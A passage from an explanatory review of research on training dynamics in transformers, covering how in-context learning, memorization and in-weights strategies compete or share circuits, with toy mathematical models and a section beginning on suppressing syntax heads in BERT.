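1. At each label's position, heads in layer 1 attend to the previous token, which is the image, and copy information about it. The position holding 25 now also carries information about P, and the position holding 24 carries information about Q.
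2. At the query, heads in layer 2 look for the position that carries P. They attend to it and copy the label there, which is 25.

In CIWL, layer 1 does something else:

1. At each label's position, heads in layer 1 attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads turn the label into something like a typical image of the character that had this label in training. The position holding 24 would then carry P, and the position holding 25 would carry Q.
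2. At the query, heads in layer 2 look for the position that carries P, as before. They now find 24 and copy it.

So the network can change its answer from 25 to 24 without layer 2 changing. Singh and colleagues could not directly check what layer 1 writes at the label positions, so that part of the account is an inference from how little layer 2 changes.

The attention patterns fit the account. At the label positions, most of layer 1's attention went either to the previous token or to the label itself. A head that attends more to one must attend less to the other, so the two strategies compete for attention at these positions.

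The heads in layer 2 attended from the query to the correct label. To test whether they also copied it, the researchers switched on one head at a time and forced it to split its attention between the two labels in different proportions. The network's answer followed the attention almost perfectly.

Layer 2 also relied heavily on layer 1 in the finished network. Without layer 1's contribution to the keys, which determine where layer 2 attends, accuracy on the CIWL test fell from 98.7% to 57.5%. Without its contribution to the values, which determine what layer 2 copies, accuracy fell to 59.3%. Removing its contribution to the queries lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points. This reliance is odd, because a one-layer transformer can learn CIWL just as well. But an induction circuit relies on layer 1 in the same way, which led Singh and colleagues to ask whether the two strategies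 shared parts.

### Exchanging layers between checkpoints

To find out which layer caused the switch, the researchers built hybrid networks from checkpoints of the same run. In one set, they combined layer 1 from each checkpoint with the layer 2 from the end of training and its final step, which turns vectors into label scores. For checkpoints after the flat stretch at the start of training, each hybrid behaved like the original network at the same checkpoint. The hybrids used ICL when layer 1 came from the ICL period and CIWL when it came from later. The final layer 2 could therefore still run ICL, although the finished network no longer did.

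In the other set, layer 1 came from one chosen checkpoint and layer 2 from each later one. The behaviour stayed as it was at the chosen checkpoint. For example, when layer 1 came from the middle of the transition, the balance between ICL and CIWL hardly changed, no matter how much further layer 2 had trained.

These swaps are stronger evidence than attention patterns because they show what each layer does when the researchers hold the other fixed. They show that the change happens in layer 1. Like the weight transplants in Pythia models, they can't show whether either strategy helped the other form.

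### What in-context learning needs in order to form

ICL is hard to learn from scratch because several parts must work at once. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a similar two-layer network with only 50 characters and five labels. It assigned the labels afresh in every input, so memorizing them didn't help. The network first learned to choose one of the two labels present, which gave 50% accuracy. It stayed at that level for a long time, then abruptly improved to 99.99%.

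To find what delayed the abrupt improvement, the researchers used a method they call clamping. They overwrote chosen activations throughout training, so that the network learned as if one part of the circuit already worked. This separated three parts: layer 1 copying the previous token, layer 2 matching the query to the right position, and layer 2 copying the label to the output. With all of layer 1's work supplied, the abrupt improvement took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. With the first two parts supplied, the third developed smoothly, with no plateau. Each part does little to lower the loss until the others are partly in place, so at first the gradient does little to strengthen any of them.

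More characters made the matching part slower to learn, and more labels did the same for the copying part. Learning ICL on its own with 12,800 characters should therefore be very hard. In *Strategy Coopetition*, Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels in every input so that only ICL could work, and their network got stuck on a long plateau. ICL had appeared quickly on the ordinary data, where each character keeps its label, so it formed more easily when the network had an alternative.

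Their explanation is that CIWL helps build layer 2, which ICL can then use. To test this, they took layer 2 from the end of the ordinary run, when CIWL had taken over, and froze it in a new network. They then trained the rest of the new network on data that only ICL can solve, and the network learned quickly.

The frozen layer came from a run in which ICL had worked well for millions of sequences, so ICL itself might have shaped it. The researchers therefore trained another network only on sequences like those in the CIWL test, where ICL is useless because the query's character never appears among the examples. They froze layer 2 from various checkpoints of this run and again trained the rest of the network on data that only ICL can solve. ICL formed with layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training, but not with earlier or later ones.

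This is good evidence that a layer 2 built for CIWL can serve ICL, since ICL had no part in building it. Early in training, the layer presumably can't yet match or copy well enough, and Singh and colleagues suggest that later it becomes too specialized. Layer 2 from the end of the ordinary run could still support ICL, while the late layers without a history of ICL could not, even though both came from networks that had settled on CIWL. The simplest explanation is that the ICL period left layer 2 more flexible than CIWL required, and that it stayed flexible after ICL faded.

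It is less certain how much this help matters in an ordinary run, where ICL was already present at about 3 million sequences, well before the CIWL-only run produced a usable layer 2. The two runs used different data, so their timings need not match, but the experiment can't identify when CIWL helped. In ordinary training, ICL and CIWL also both push layer 2 toward the same computation from the start, so it may be misleading to say that CIWL formed the layer and ICL later reused it.

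Once CIWL is complete, it prevents ICL. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the ordinary data. Early checkpoints went through a period of ICL before returning to CIWL, while later ones kept using CIWL throughout. By the time of the later checkpoints, the network was already giving the right answers, so there was little loss left for ICL to reduce.

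This may explain why ICL never appears on some data. ICL did not emerge with 1,600 characters and five drawings of each, and the researchers suspect that CIWL formed too quickly. With 20 drawings of each character instead of five, ICL again rose and fell, but more weakly.

### Does CIWL need in-context learning first?

Transient ICL looks like a scaffold for CIWL because it appears first, uses much of the same circuit, and fades as CIWL takes over. If it were a scaffold, blocking it should prevent, delay or weaken CIWL.

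Singh and colleagues tested this by preventing the heads in layer 1 from attending to the previous token throughout training, while leaving the data unchanged. ICL never appeared, and CIWL developed much as usual.

CIWL also formed in the run where ICL was useless and in one-layer transformers, which can't build an induction circuit. These results alone leave some doubt, because a different dataset or architecture might produce CIWL in another way. The suppression experiment removes most of that doubt because it changed only what layer 1 could attend to.

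ICL mostly neither helped nor hindered CIWL, though it may have competed with it weakly. In the ordinary run, the loss on the CIWL test rose briefly before falling again, and a simplified mathematical model of the two strategies reproduces this bump. Singh and colleagues speculate that ICL, as it forms, temporarily sets CIWL back. Since CIWL followed a similar course when they blocked ICL, any overall delay was small.

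The help found in these experiments runs in the opposite direction, from CIWL, the strategy that wins in the end, to ICL, which appears first and then fades. ICL forms very slowly without a working layer 2 and can't run without one. In layer 1, attention to the label itself competes with ICL. CIWL contains both parts, so it helps ICL while CIWL is half-formed but blocks ICL once CIWL is complete. Neither part is a scaffold for ICL, because ICL always needs layer 2 and the layer 1 attention competes with it.

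Another of their experiments shows that ablating heads after training can have a very different effect from suppressing them throughout training. In the ordinary run, heads 1, 4 and 7 of layer 1 acted as previous-token heads. Ablating them in checkpoints from around the peak of ICL reduced performance on the ICL test to chance. The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting weights with these three heads switched off throughout. ICL appeared only slightly later and faded a little more slowly. The circuit depended on those heads once it had formed around them, but other heads could take their place if the original three were missing from the start.

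This is also evidence against the idea that ICL appears because the random starting weights happen to contain most of an induction circuit. If heads 1, 4 and 7 took on their role because of lucky starting weights, removing them should have done more damage.

The rise and fall of ICL depends on details of the network. In two-layer networks without feed-forward layers, ICL emerged only when the network could learn its own position representations, not when it used either of two standard fixed schemes. In networks with feed-forward layers, the main result looked similar, but with five drawings per character ICL faded and then came back. Singh and colleagues kept to the simpler networks partly because such reversals make it hard to say which strategy the network ends up using.

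They think CIWL eventually replaces ICL because ICL's matching task is harder. ICL must match the query to whichever drawing is in the input, while CIWL matches it to a label that never changes. When they made the matching drawing identical to the query, ICL persisted.

### When an easier solution delays a better one

ICL and CIWL both solve the character task. In other cases, the early solution is only partly right, and it may help or hinder learning of the full one.

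*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) studies two-layer, attention-only transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each sequence came from a new, randomly chosen chain, usually with two or three possible tokens, so the network had to work out the probabilities from the sequence itself.

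An easy approach is to count how often each token has appeared so far, which is called a unigram strategy. The better approach, a bigram strategy, is to count what has followed the current token:

*p*(next token is *j* | current token is *i*) = (*c*_ij + 1) / (*N*_i + *k*)

Here *c*_ij is the number of times *j* has followed *i*, *N*_i is the number of times any token has followed *i*, and *k* is the number of possible tokens. After the sequence a b a b a b a b a, the unigram strategy gives b a slightly lower probability than a, since there are four b's and five a's. But b followed each of the first four a's, so the bigram strategy gives it a probability of (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 83%.

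The networks first gave every token the same probability. They quickly moved to the unigram strategy, stayed close to it for a long time, and then switched abruptly to the bigram strategy. By the end of training, layer 1 attended to the previous token and layer 2 attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, so the two layers formed a statistical version of the induction circuit. One-layer networks never got beyond the unigram strategy, even with eight times as much training.

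Edelman and colleagues asked whether the unigram stage was useful or "just a by-product of the learning procedure". They trained networks on a range of two-token chains. At one end of the range, the next token hardly depended on the current one, so using unigrams was nearly the best strategy. At the other end, both tokens were about equally likely to be followed by themselves, for instance about 80% of the time each. Both tokens then appear about equally often over a long sequence, so counting them gives almost no help in predicting the next token.

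Networks that had trained on mirror-image chains learned much faster than the others, with no long plateau, when all were tested on the original mixture of chains. The bigram circuit therefore does not need a unigram stage to form, and the unigram strategy seems to compete with it.

A simplified model suggests how the delay could arise. It gives token *i* a score by going through each earlier appearance of *i* and looking back from there. One set of weights, *v*, says how much each distance back counts, with *v*₁ for the token itself and *v*₂ for the one before it. A table *W* says how much credit to give each pairing of the current token with the token found. Both strategies are special cases:

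- **Unigram:** only *v*₁ is non-zero and all entries of *W* are equal. The score is the number of times *i* has appeared.
- **Bigram:** only *v*₂ is non-zero and *W* gives credit only for identical tokens. The score is the number of times *i* has followed the current token.

When training starts from uniform weights, the first step moves *W* in the right direction, and the entries for identical tokens grow about four times as fast as the others. But the step increases *v*₁ the most, which is wrong. If *W* is still nearly uniform at this point, the model roughly follows the unigram strategy. *v*₂ becomes the largest only in the second step, when *W* has begun to distinguish the tokens. On mirror-image chains, the strong initial push towards *v*₁ disappears.

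Edelman and colleagues are right to say only that the unigram solution "may delay" the bigram one. They removed the unigram strategy by changing the data, and the new data may also make bigrams easier to learn for other reasons. In a proof about the simplified model, they use mirror-image chains as the examples that carry the most information about the solution. The simplified model also spends little or no time on the unigram strategy in practice, so its explanation of the transformer's long plateau remains a conjecture. An experiment that blocked the unigram strategy but kept the original chains would distinguish the effect of removing the strategy from the effect of changing the data.

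Memorized associations can cause a similar delay. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to complete pairs of tokens. Most common tokens had a usual partner, which the network could memorize, but some inputs contained rare tokens or unusual partners, and only the context gave the answer. They found that memorization came first and delayed the induction circuit. This reverses the usual order described in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), in which a network that could use either strategy starts with ICL and gradually switches to in-weights learning.

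They proved how large the effect is for a simplified network with a big vocabulary and fully memorized pairs:

gradient for ICL ≈ (*f*_r + (1 − *f*_r) · *f*_v) × gradient for ICL without memorization

where *f*_r is the share of inputs that ask about a rare token and *f*_v is the share of the remaining inputs in which a common token has an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the induction circuit receives only 19% of the gradient it would otherwise get. On the other 81% of inputs, memorization already gives the right answer and the loss is close to zero. The same effect may have delayed the later subject-verb agreement head in Pythia-1B.

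The difference in order probably comes from how hard the associations are to memorize. In the network that Musat and colleagues analysed, a single direction in the weights covers all the usual pairs. The network in *Strategy Coopetition* had to learn 12,800 characters, each in 20 drawings, with vectors of only 64 numbers.

Musat and colleagues also found that induction circuits that do the same job can help or compete with each other. In a three-layer network with one head per layer, these circuits can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The first two share a previous-token head in layer 1 and seem to cooperate. The third needs layer 2 for a different purpose and competes with both. Which circuit won depended on the starting weights, including those of parts outside the winning circuit.

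In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) observed a hybrid strategy that gives way to one using the full context, the opposite of the change from ICL to CIWL. They trained a two-layer network on three tasks that assigned different labels to the same items. Each input gave four labelled examples from one task, then a query that was not among them, so the network could not copy the answer and had to identify the task.

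Accuracy rose in three jumps. At first, the network used memorized labels rather than the examples, and accuracy reached 30–40%. It then combined what it had memorized with the labels in the input, a strategy similar to CIWL, which raised accuracy to about 75%. Finally, layer 1 joined each example to its label, layer 2 used the joined pairs, and accuracy reached 100%.

The hybrid works by elimination. With two tasks, the network stores two possible labels for the query. If every item has its own label within a task and the query's item is not among the examples, the correct label can't appear in the input. So if one of the two stored labels appears, the other must be correct. With four examples and *K* items, this gives an accuracy of ½ + 2/(*K* − 1), or 79% for eight items and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to the hybrid's attention pattern came very close to these figures.

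With 128 or more items, accuracy jumped straight from the first level to the last. The hybrid may still have formed, because with so many items it would barely improve accuracy and so would not show in the accuracy curve. This result therefore leaves open whether the final circuit needs the hybrid. In a network with two heads per layer, Minegishi and colleagues found the hybrid's attention pattern in one head at around step 30,000, even though accuracy was rising smoothly. Adding enough random variation to the items to make them hard to memorize also removed the intermediate levels, but it changed the data too. Blocking the hybrid's attention pattern on the original data, as Singh and colleagues did with previous-token attention, would be a more direct test of whether the final circuit needs it.

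## Mathematical models of helping and competing

In the two-layer transformers studied in *Strategy Coopetition*, in-context learning (ICL) and context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) share one layer and compete over the other. Singh and colleagues modeled this with a loss function simple enough to work through by hand, which shows how an early mechanism can help and hinder a later one at the same time. Other researchers explain the rise and fall of ICL with models in which the strategies share nothing.

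### Two mechanisms with shared parts

The toy model has no tokens and no attention. Training adjusts four vectors, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, to match four fixed target vectors, written here as *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The loss combines two errors:

*E*₁ = ‖*A*⊗*B*⊗*C* − *a*⊗*b*⊗*c*‖²

*E*₂ = ‖*D*⊗*B*⊗*C* − *d*⊗*b*⊗*c*‖²

*L* = (*E*₁ + μ₁) · *E*₂ + α‖*a*⊗*d*‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the expression inside. If *a*, *b* or *c* is zero, the whole product *a*⊗*b*⊗*c* is zero, just as a circuit fails when one of its parts is missing.

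- ***E*₁** is the error of the fast mechanism, which stands for ICL.
- ***E*₂** is the error of the slow mechanism, which stands for CIWL.
- ***b* and *c*** belong to both mechanisms and stand for layer 2.
- ***a* and *d*** stand for the two competing uses of layer 1, where the layer-swapping experiments located the switch between strategies.
- **μ₁** favours the slow mechanism in the long run. When the fast mechanism is perfect, *E*₁ is zero but a loss of μ₁ · *E*₂ remains.
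- **α** sets the penalty for having both *a* and *d*.

The loss reaches zero when *b*, *c* and *d* match their targets and *a* is zero. In the simulations, *d* had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20 each, which made *d* slower to learn. With μ₁ and α both at 0.1, the fast mechanism's error dropped quickly and then rose again as *d* formed and *a* returned to zero. This happened in most of the 12 runs, which had different random starts, but in some runs the vectors never left the initial plateau.

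### How the fast mechanism changes the slow one's gradient

Differentiating the loss gives the gradient for each vector (the one for *c* has the same form as the one for *b*):

∂*L*/∂*a* = *E*₂ · ∂*E*₁/∂*a* + 2α‖*d*‖² *a*

∂*L*/∂*d* = (*E*₁ + μ₁) · ∂*E*₂/∂*d* + 2α‖*a*‖² *d*

∂*L*/∂*b* = *E*₂ · ∂*E*₁/∂*b* + (*E*₁ + μ₁) · ∂*E*₂/∂*b*

The slow mechanism's main gradient is multiplied by *E*₁ + μ₁, the fast mechanism's remaining error plus the offset. Suppose that every target has length one and that training starts near zero. *E*₁ is then about 1 at first, so the factor is about 1.1. Once the fast mechanism has formed, *E*₁ is close to zero and the factor is 0.1, an eleventh of what it was. (Singh and colleagues start from random values that are not close to zero, so the factor starts elsewhere in their simulations.)

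But the fast mechanism also trains *b* and *c*, which the slow one needs. Their effect on *d* is visible in the remaining part of its gradient:

∂*E*₂/∂*d* = −2(*b*·*B*)(*c*·*C*) *D* + 2‖*b*‖²‖*c*‖² *d*

The overlap *b*·*B* is near 0 before *b* is trained and 1 when *b* matches its target, and likewise for *c*·*C*. The first term pulls *d* towards its target with a strength that depends on both overlaps. If each overlap is 0.1 before the fast mechanism forms, the pull is 1.1 × 2 × 0.01, or 0.022. Once the fast mechanism has fully trained *b* and *c*, the pull is 0.1 × 2 × 1, or 0.2, which is about nine times as strong even though the factor in front falls from 1.1 to 0.1.

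If *b* and *c* had already reached overlaps of 0.5 without the fast mechanism, the pull would have been 0.55, and the fast mechanism would have reduced it. So the fast mechanism helps while the shared parts are undeveloped, but hinders once they would have developed enough without it.

The fast mechanism fades under the same equations. While *a*, *b* and *c* match their targets, *d* grows until it is halfway to its own target, where the penalty balances the pull toward that target. But the penalty also shrinks *a*, and the pull that would restore *a* is multiplied by *E*₂, which has fallen to a quarter. As *a* shrinks, the penalty on *d* weakens and the factor *E*₁ + μ₁ rises again, so *d* grows further. With μ₁ and α at 0.1 and the shared parts fully trained, *a* and *d* never reach a balance, and *a* ends at zero.

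If μ₁ is zero, the factor on *d*'s main gradient vanishes once the fast mechanism is complete. Nothing then pulls *d* towards its target, and the penalty removes what has already formed. In simulations with μ₁ = 0, the fast mechanism formed first and stayed.

### What blocking one mechanism would do

The toy model can also represent an idealized form of suppression, in which *a* or *d* stays at zero throughout training. The results in the table below are derived from the loss function rather than from an experiment, under the same assumptions about targets and starting values.

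| | Ordinary training | *a* fixed at zero | *d* fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor on the slow mechanism's gradient | 1.1, falling towards 0.1, then rising as *a* fades | 1.1 throughout | not applicable |
| Factor on the fast mechanism's gradient | 1, falling to 0 | not applicable | 1 throughout |
| What trains *b* and *c* | both mechanisms | slow mechanism only | fast mechanism only |
| Penalty for having both | yes | none | none |
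| Mechanism at the end | slow | slow | fast |
| Loss at the end | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The slow mechanism can still form when *a* is fixed at zero, so it does not need the fast one. It might form sooner, because its factor stays high and the penalty is gone, or later, because *b* and *c* have one fewer source of training. The fast mechanism could therefore be a competitor or a weak scaffold, depending on the starting values and on how slowly *d* learns. The shared vectors are lasting foundations in either case.

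When Singh and colleagues blocked ICL in the real transformer, CIWL developed much as usual. Under the toy model, this could be because the help and the hindrance were both weak, or because both were substantial and cancelled out. The overall course of CIWL isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

If *d* were fixed at zero, the fast mechanism would never fade, but it would lose some help at the start. The early pull on *b* is proportional to (*a*·*A*) + 1.1(*d*·*D*), so if *a* and *d* are equally close to their targets, removing *d* takes away just over half of the pull. The help goes in the same direction in the transformer, where CIWL prepares the layer that ICL needs. The size of the effect matches less well, because losing half the pull suggests a delay, whereas the transformer got stuck on a long plateau when only ICL could solve the task.

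### A prediction about identical drawings

If ICL fades because it ends up slightly worse than CIWL, it should persist on data that remove this disadvantage. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the matching drawing in the input identical to the query, instead of a different drawing of the same character. Each character still had 20 drawings that shared one label, so CIWL had the same associations to learn.

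In the small network, the score on the flip test rose to 100% and stayed there. The researchers repeated the experiment with the 12-layer transformers from the 2023 paper, making all three matching images identical to the query. ICL again showed no sign of declining. This result is less decisive because ICL fades more slowly in the larger model and had not fully disappeared by the end of the ordinary run either.

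The experiment supports the role of μ₁ in the model, although identical drawings may also make ICL faster to learn. It provides no evidence for shared parts, because any account in which ICL is replaced by a strategy that fits the training data better would predict the same result.

### Memorization can slow in-context learning without sharing its parts

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, studied a case where memorization and in-context learning (ICL) use separate parts of the model. They created *K* random items, each with one of two labels. Every input contained *n* labelled items, usually 100, followed by a query that repeated one of them. A one-layer transformer memorized the labels when *K* was well below about 10,000 and learned ICL when *K* was well above that.

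To explain this threshold, they built a minimal model in which a feed-forward network memorizes labels, an attention head performs ICL, and the model adds their scores. Two numbers describe the head: β is how strongly it favours the matching item, and *w* is how much its output counts. Early in training, they change as follows:

d*w*/d*t* = (*c*₁/*n*)(e^β − *c*₂*w*)

dβ/d*t* = (*c*₁/*n*) · *w* · e^β

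Both *c*₁ and *c*₂ depend on what the feed-forward network has memorized. The important one is *c*₁, the average probability that the feed-forward network gives to the wrong label, which starts near ½. If it falls to 0.01, the head learns at a fiftieth of the original speed, and if memorization finishes before the head has learned ICL, the head never learns it. This model has no counterpart to the rising overlaps, so memorization can only hinder ICL.

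The model's quantitative predictions held in the full one-layer transformer. The time needed to memorize *K* items grew roughly as *K*^0.7, which implies that the threshold should grow as *n*^1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41. Near the threshold, most of about 250 runs with different random starts either learned ICL early or never learned it, as should happen in a race between two processes when one finishes abruptly.

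Musat and colleagues proved that the data can speed up one side of such a race. In their simplified transformer, if the pair that answers the query appears *b* times in a long input, the induction circuit's gradient is about *b* times as large. (This *b* is a count, not the vector in the toy model.)

Nguyen and Reddy explain the fading of ICL differently from Singh and colleagues. After ICL has formed, their loss is approximately

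*L* ≈ ⟨e^(−φ)⟩ · e^(−*w*) + λ*w*²/2

where φ is the memorizing network's score in favour of the right label, the angle brackets mean an average over items, and λ is the strength of L2 regularization on *w*. The first term is a product of two errors, as in the toy model with μ₁ = 0. In both models, such a product gives the network no reason to abandon the mechanism that formed first. ICL fades in this model only if λ is above zero. Memorization continues very slowly, the benefit of a large *w* shrinks, and eventually it no longer covers the regularization cost.

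In the full one-layer transformer, ICL likewise faded when Nguyen and Reddy regularized the attention head more heavily than the feed-forward network. Such uneven regularization does not easily explain why ICL fades in *Strategy Coopetition*, since Singh and colleagues list no weight decay among their training settings. The explanation also seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that L2 regularization could prevent ICL from fading. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that regularizing a whole network affects several circuits at once, which makes the net effect hard to predict.

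### A better fit against a simpler solution

Another explanation is that networks learn simple solutions first and replace them with complicated ones that fit the training data better. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, tested this kind of competition with Markov chains. Edelman and colleagues had used a new chain for every sequence, but Park and colleagues drew all training sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains. A two-layer transformer could therefore either estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself ("inference") or identify which stored chain the sequence resembled ("retrieval"). Each approach could use unigram or bigram counts, giving four strategies.

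The transformer's predictions were fitted as a weighted average of the four strategies. With 64 training chains, bigram inference replaced unigram inference, and after about 1,000 steps bigram retrieval began to gradually replace bigram inference. Retrieval is better on the training chains but worse on new ones. The weights were fitted only on training chains, yet they also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

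When each token was changed to also encode the transition that led to it, the unigram retrieval stage disappeared, but bigram retrieval still formed. Bigram retrieval therefore doesn't always need unigram retrieval first, although this was a rough test because the new tokens already contained some of the information needed to find pairs.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, put the trade-off into a formula. They treat a network as if it were weighing two strategies: a memorizing one that knows the particular tasks in the training data, and a generalizing one that knows only what kinds of task are likely. In slightly simplified notation, the network's preference is

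log(*P*_mem / *P*_gen) = γ · *t*^*p* · Δ*L* − Δ*C*

Here *P*_mem and *P*_gen are the weights on the two strategies and *t* is the number of training steps. Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing strategy's loss is on the training data, and Δ*C* is how much more complex it is. The constant γ sets the scale, and the exponent *p*, which is less than one, makes each additional step count for less. To estimate complexity, the researchers measured the compressed size of the code and data needed for each strategy.

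At first, *t* is small and the complexity term favours generalizing. Later, the loss term can overtake it, and the network switches at

*t*\* = (Δ*C* / (γ · Δ*L*))^(1/*p*)

If *p* were ½, doubling the extra complexity would make the generalizing strategy last four times as long. Adding tasks makes memorization more complex, so the switch should come disproportionately later. The researchers observed this in their transformers. They fitted only three numbers to checkpoints from 11 training runs and closely predicted the transformers' outputs, including in runs not used for the fit. On linear regression problems, the average *R*² was 0.97 (1 is a perfect fit).

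One of their tasks shows that ICL can be transient even when induction heads play no part. Each sequence was in effect a series of coloured balls drawn from one of many urns, and the network had to predict the next draw. Only the number of balls of each colour matters, so an induction head, which uses order, would not help. The transformers still moved from estimating the proportions afresh from each sequence to recognizing the urns they had trained on.

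This account predicts which strategy a network will follow but doesn't describe the circuits behind it, so it can't show whether the simple strategy helped the complicated one form. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that compressed file size may be a poor measure of how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement.

### Which observations separate the accounts

The clearest evidence for shared parts is that ICL can form more easily when the network also learns a competing strategy. In *Strategy Coopetition*, ICL stalled without CIWL and formed quickly only when the network was given layer 2 from a network that had learned CIWL. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, by contrast, ICL forms fastest when memorization is impossible, because *c*₁ then stays at ½. Neither a race between separate circuits nor a preference for simple solutions predicts that learning CIWL would help ICL form. But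 the urn task shows that transience can occur without shared layers of this kind.

Learning speed can affect which solution a network learns, even when the possible solutions stay the same. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains, as Park and colleagues had. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized them without developing an induction circuit. With more, the induction circuit formed first. They then slowed learning in one part of the induction circuit by scaling the gradient on previous-token attention. This roughly doubled the threshold, though the network's computation was otherwise unchanged.

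The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues doesn't obviously account for this result. Slowing one circuit changes neither the loss nor the complexity of either strategy, so the formula could capture the effect only through its fitted constants. Gibson and colleagues also sped up memorization by telling the network which chain each sequence came from, which raised the threshold about tenfold. This result doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because the extra information makes memorizing simpler as well as faster.

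Gibson and colleagues also found signs of a second limit, at about 7,000 chains, above which they expect the network to keep the induction circuit indefinitely. They attribute this limit to the network's capacity to store chains. Between the two limits, the induction circuit formed and later gave way to memorization. The delay before memorization took over grew as the inverse square of the distance to the upper limit, so halving that distance made the circuit last about four times as long. Speed and capacity can therefore both matter in the same network, at different amounts of data.

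In these networks, the induction and memorizing circuits share layer 1, whereas ICL and CIWL share layer 2. Both circuits use previous-token attention in layer 1. In layer 2, the induction circuit looks for matches, while the memorizing circuit averages over the whole sequence to identify the chain. Induction might therefore prepare layer 1 for memorization, but it is not necessary, since networks trained on few chains reached the same memorizing circuit without it.

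The findings on width are harder to reconcile. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that wider networks kept ICL for longer, but Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before bigram inference appeared. Wurgaft and colleagues also saw more memorization with wider feed-forward layers, which their fit accounts for with a smaller penalty on complexity. Extra width can apparently reduce competition for space or make memorization easier, and which effect is larger may depend on the task.

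### Why early interventions can have lasting effects

In all of these models, a mechanism that has already reduced the loss leaves less gradient for competing mechanisms. A brief intervention can therefore have permanent effects if it comes early enough to change which mechanism reduces the loss first. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) shows this in networks that only multiply and add. Its starting point was a classic experiment in which covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life caused permanent loss of vision in that eye.

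Their network sends the same input through two pathways, A and B, and adds the results. Consider one feature of the task with strength *s*, and suppose that each pathway has *m* layers whose weights for that feature all have the same size, *u*_A or *u*_B. Up to a constant, pathway B then learns at the rate

d*u*_B/d*t* = *u*_B^(*m*−1) · (*s* − *u*_A^*m* − *u*_B^*m*)

The term in brackets is the error that remains after both pathways have contributed. If A has already learned the feature, this term is zero and B learns nothing more. A small lead matters more in deeper pathways. If B's weights are half the size of A's, they grow at half the speed in a two-layer pathway, which keeps the ratio of B's weights to A's constant. With three layers, they grow at a quarter of the speed, so the ratio falls.

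Kleinman and colleagues trained a network with four layers in each pathway and stopped pathway B from learning for 150 epochs. When the block began at the start of training, pathway A learned every feature and B never caught up. When it began at epoch 400, it affected only the four weakest features, which neither pathway had learned yet. Starting it at epoch 750 made almost no difference.

B could still learn. In another run, the researchers blocked B for the first 200 epochs and also permanently prevented A from representing one feature. B later learned that feature alone, because no other feature still produced an error. Suppressing a structure early can thus change a network permanently even if that structure was never a scaffold. Here the pathways were competitors, and the network produced the same outputs whichever one won.

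Timing can also affect how well a network performs, as Chen and colleagues found when they suppressed syntax heads in the language model BERT. Kleinman and colleagues studied a simpler case, a linear network that fills in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table. They first trained it on a table built from ten underlying patterns, then on one built from five. With 2,000 known entries, long training on the first table made a three-layer network worse at filling in the second, even after 30,000 further epochs. A single-layer network did not show this effect.

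The harm also disappeared when the network was trained on 3,000 or 4,000 entries. With few known entries, many different tables fit the data, so patterns left over from the first task can remain without raising the loss. With more entries, those patterns cause errors on the training data, so gradient descent removes them.

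## Suppressing syntax heads during language model training

Most of the evidence so far that one structure can both help and hinder comes from small networks and simplified equations. Chen and colleagues found both effects in BERT, a full-sized language model that Google released in 2018. They made it easier or harder for BERT's attention heads to specialize in grammar, then measured what else changed.

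BERT is a masked language model. It learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. Chen and colleagues trained the standard 12-layer version on Wikipedia and a collection of books, hiding 15% of the tokens. Each step used 256 passages of 512 tokens, so 100,000 steps covered about 13 billion tokens. They ran each condition from three random starts.

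### Measuring syntax in attention heads

Linguists often describe the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "Birds build ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of both "birds" and "nests" is "build". In syntactic attention structure (SAS), individual attention heads specialize in particular types of link. One head might connect adjectives to their nouns, and another verbs to their objects.

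Chen and colleagues measured SAS with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), which they computed on 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles with known grammatical links:

1. For each head and each word, find the other word with the strongest attention to or from it. This is the head's guess at the parent.
2. For each type of link, choose the head that guesses right most often.
3. Calculate the share of all words for which the chosen head guesses the right parent.

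A head that is good at finding the noun an adjective modifies raises the UAS even if it is useless for every other type of link. A high UAS therefore means that the network has specialized heads, but not that it uses them.

To test grammatical ability, the researchers used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT doesn't read from left to right, so the researchers scored a sentence by hiding one token at a time and adding up the results:

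score = Σ_i log *p*(token *i* | all the other tokens)

The model is right if it scores the grammatical sentence higher than the ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 studies, reports an average published accuracy of 72%. Models do best on agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, and worse on rules that also involve meaning.

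### A penalty on syntactic attention

To control SAS during training, Chen and colleagues added a regularizer to the loss:

*L* = *L*_MLM + λ · Σ γ(*i*, *j*)

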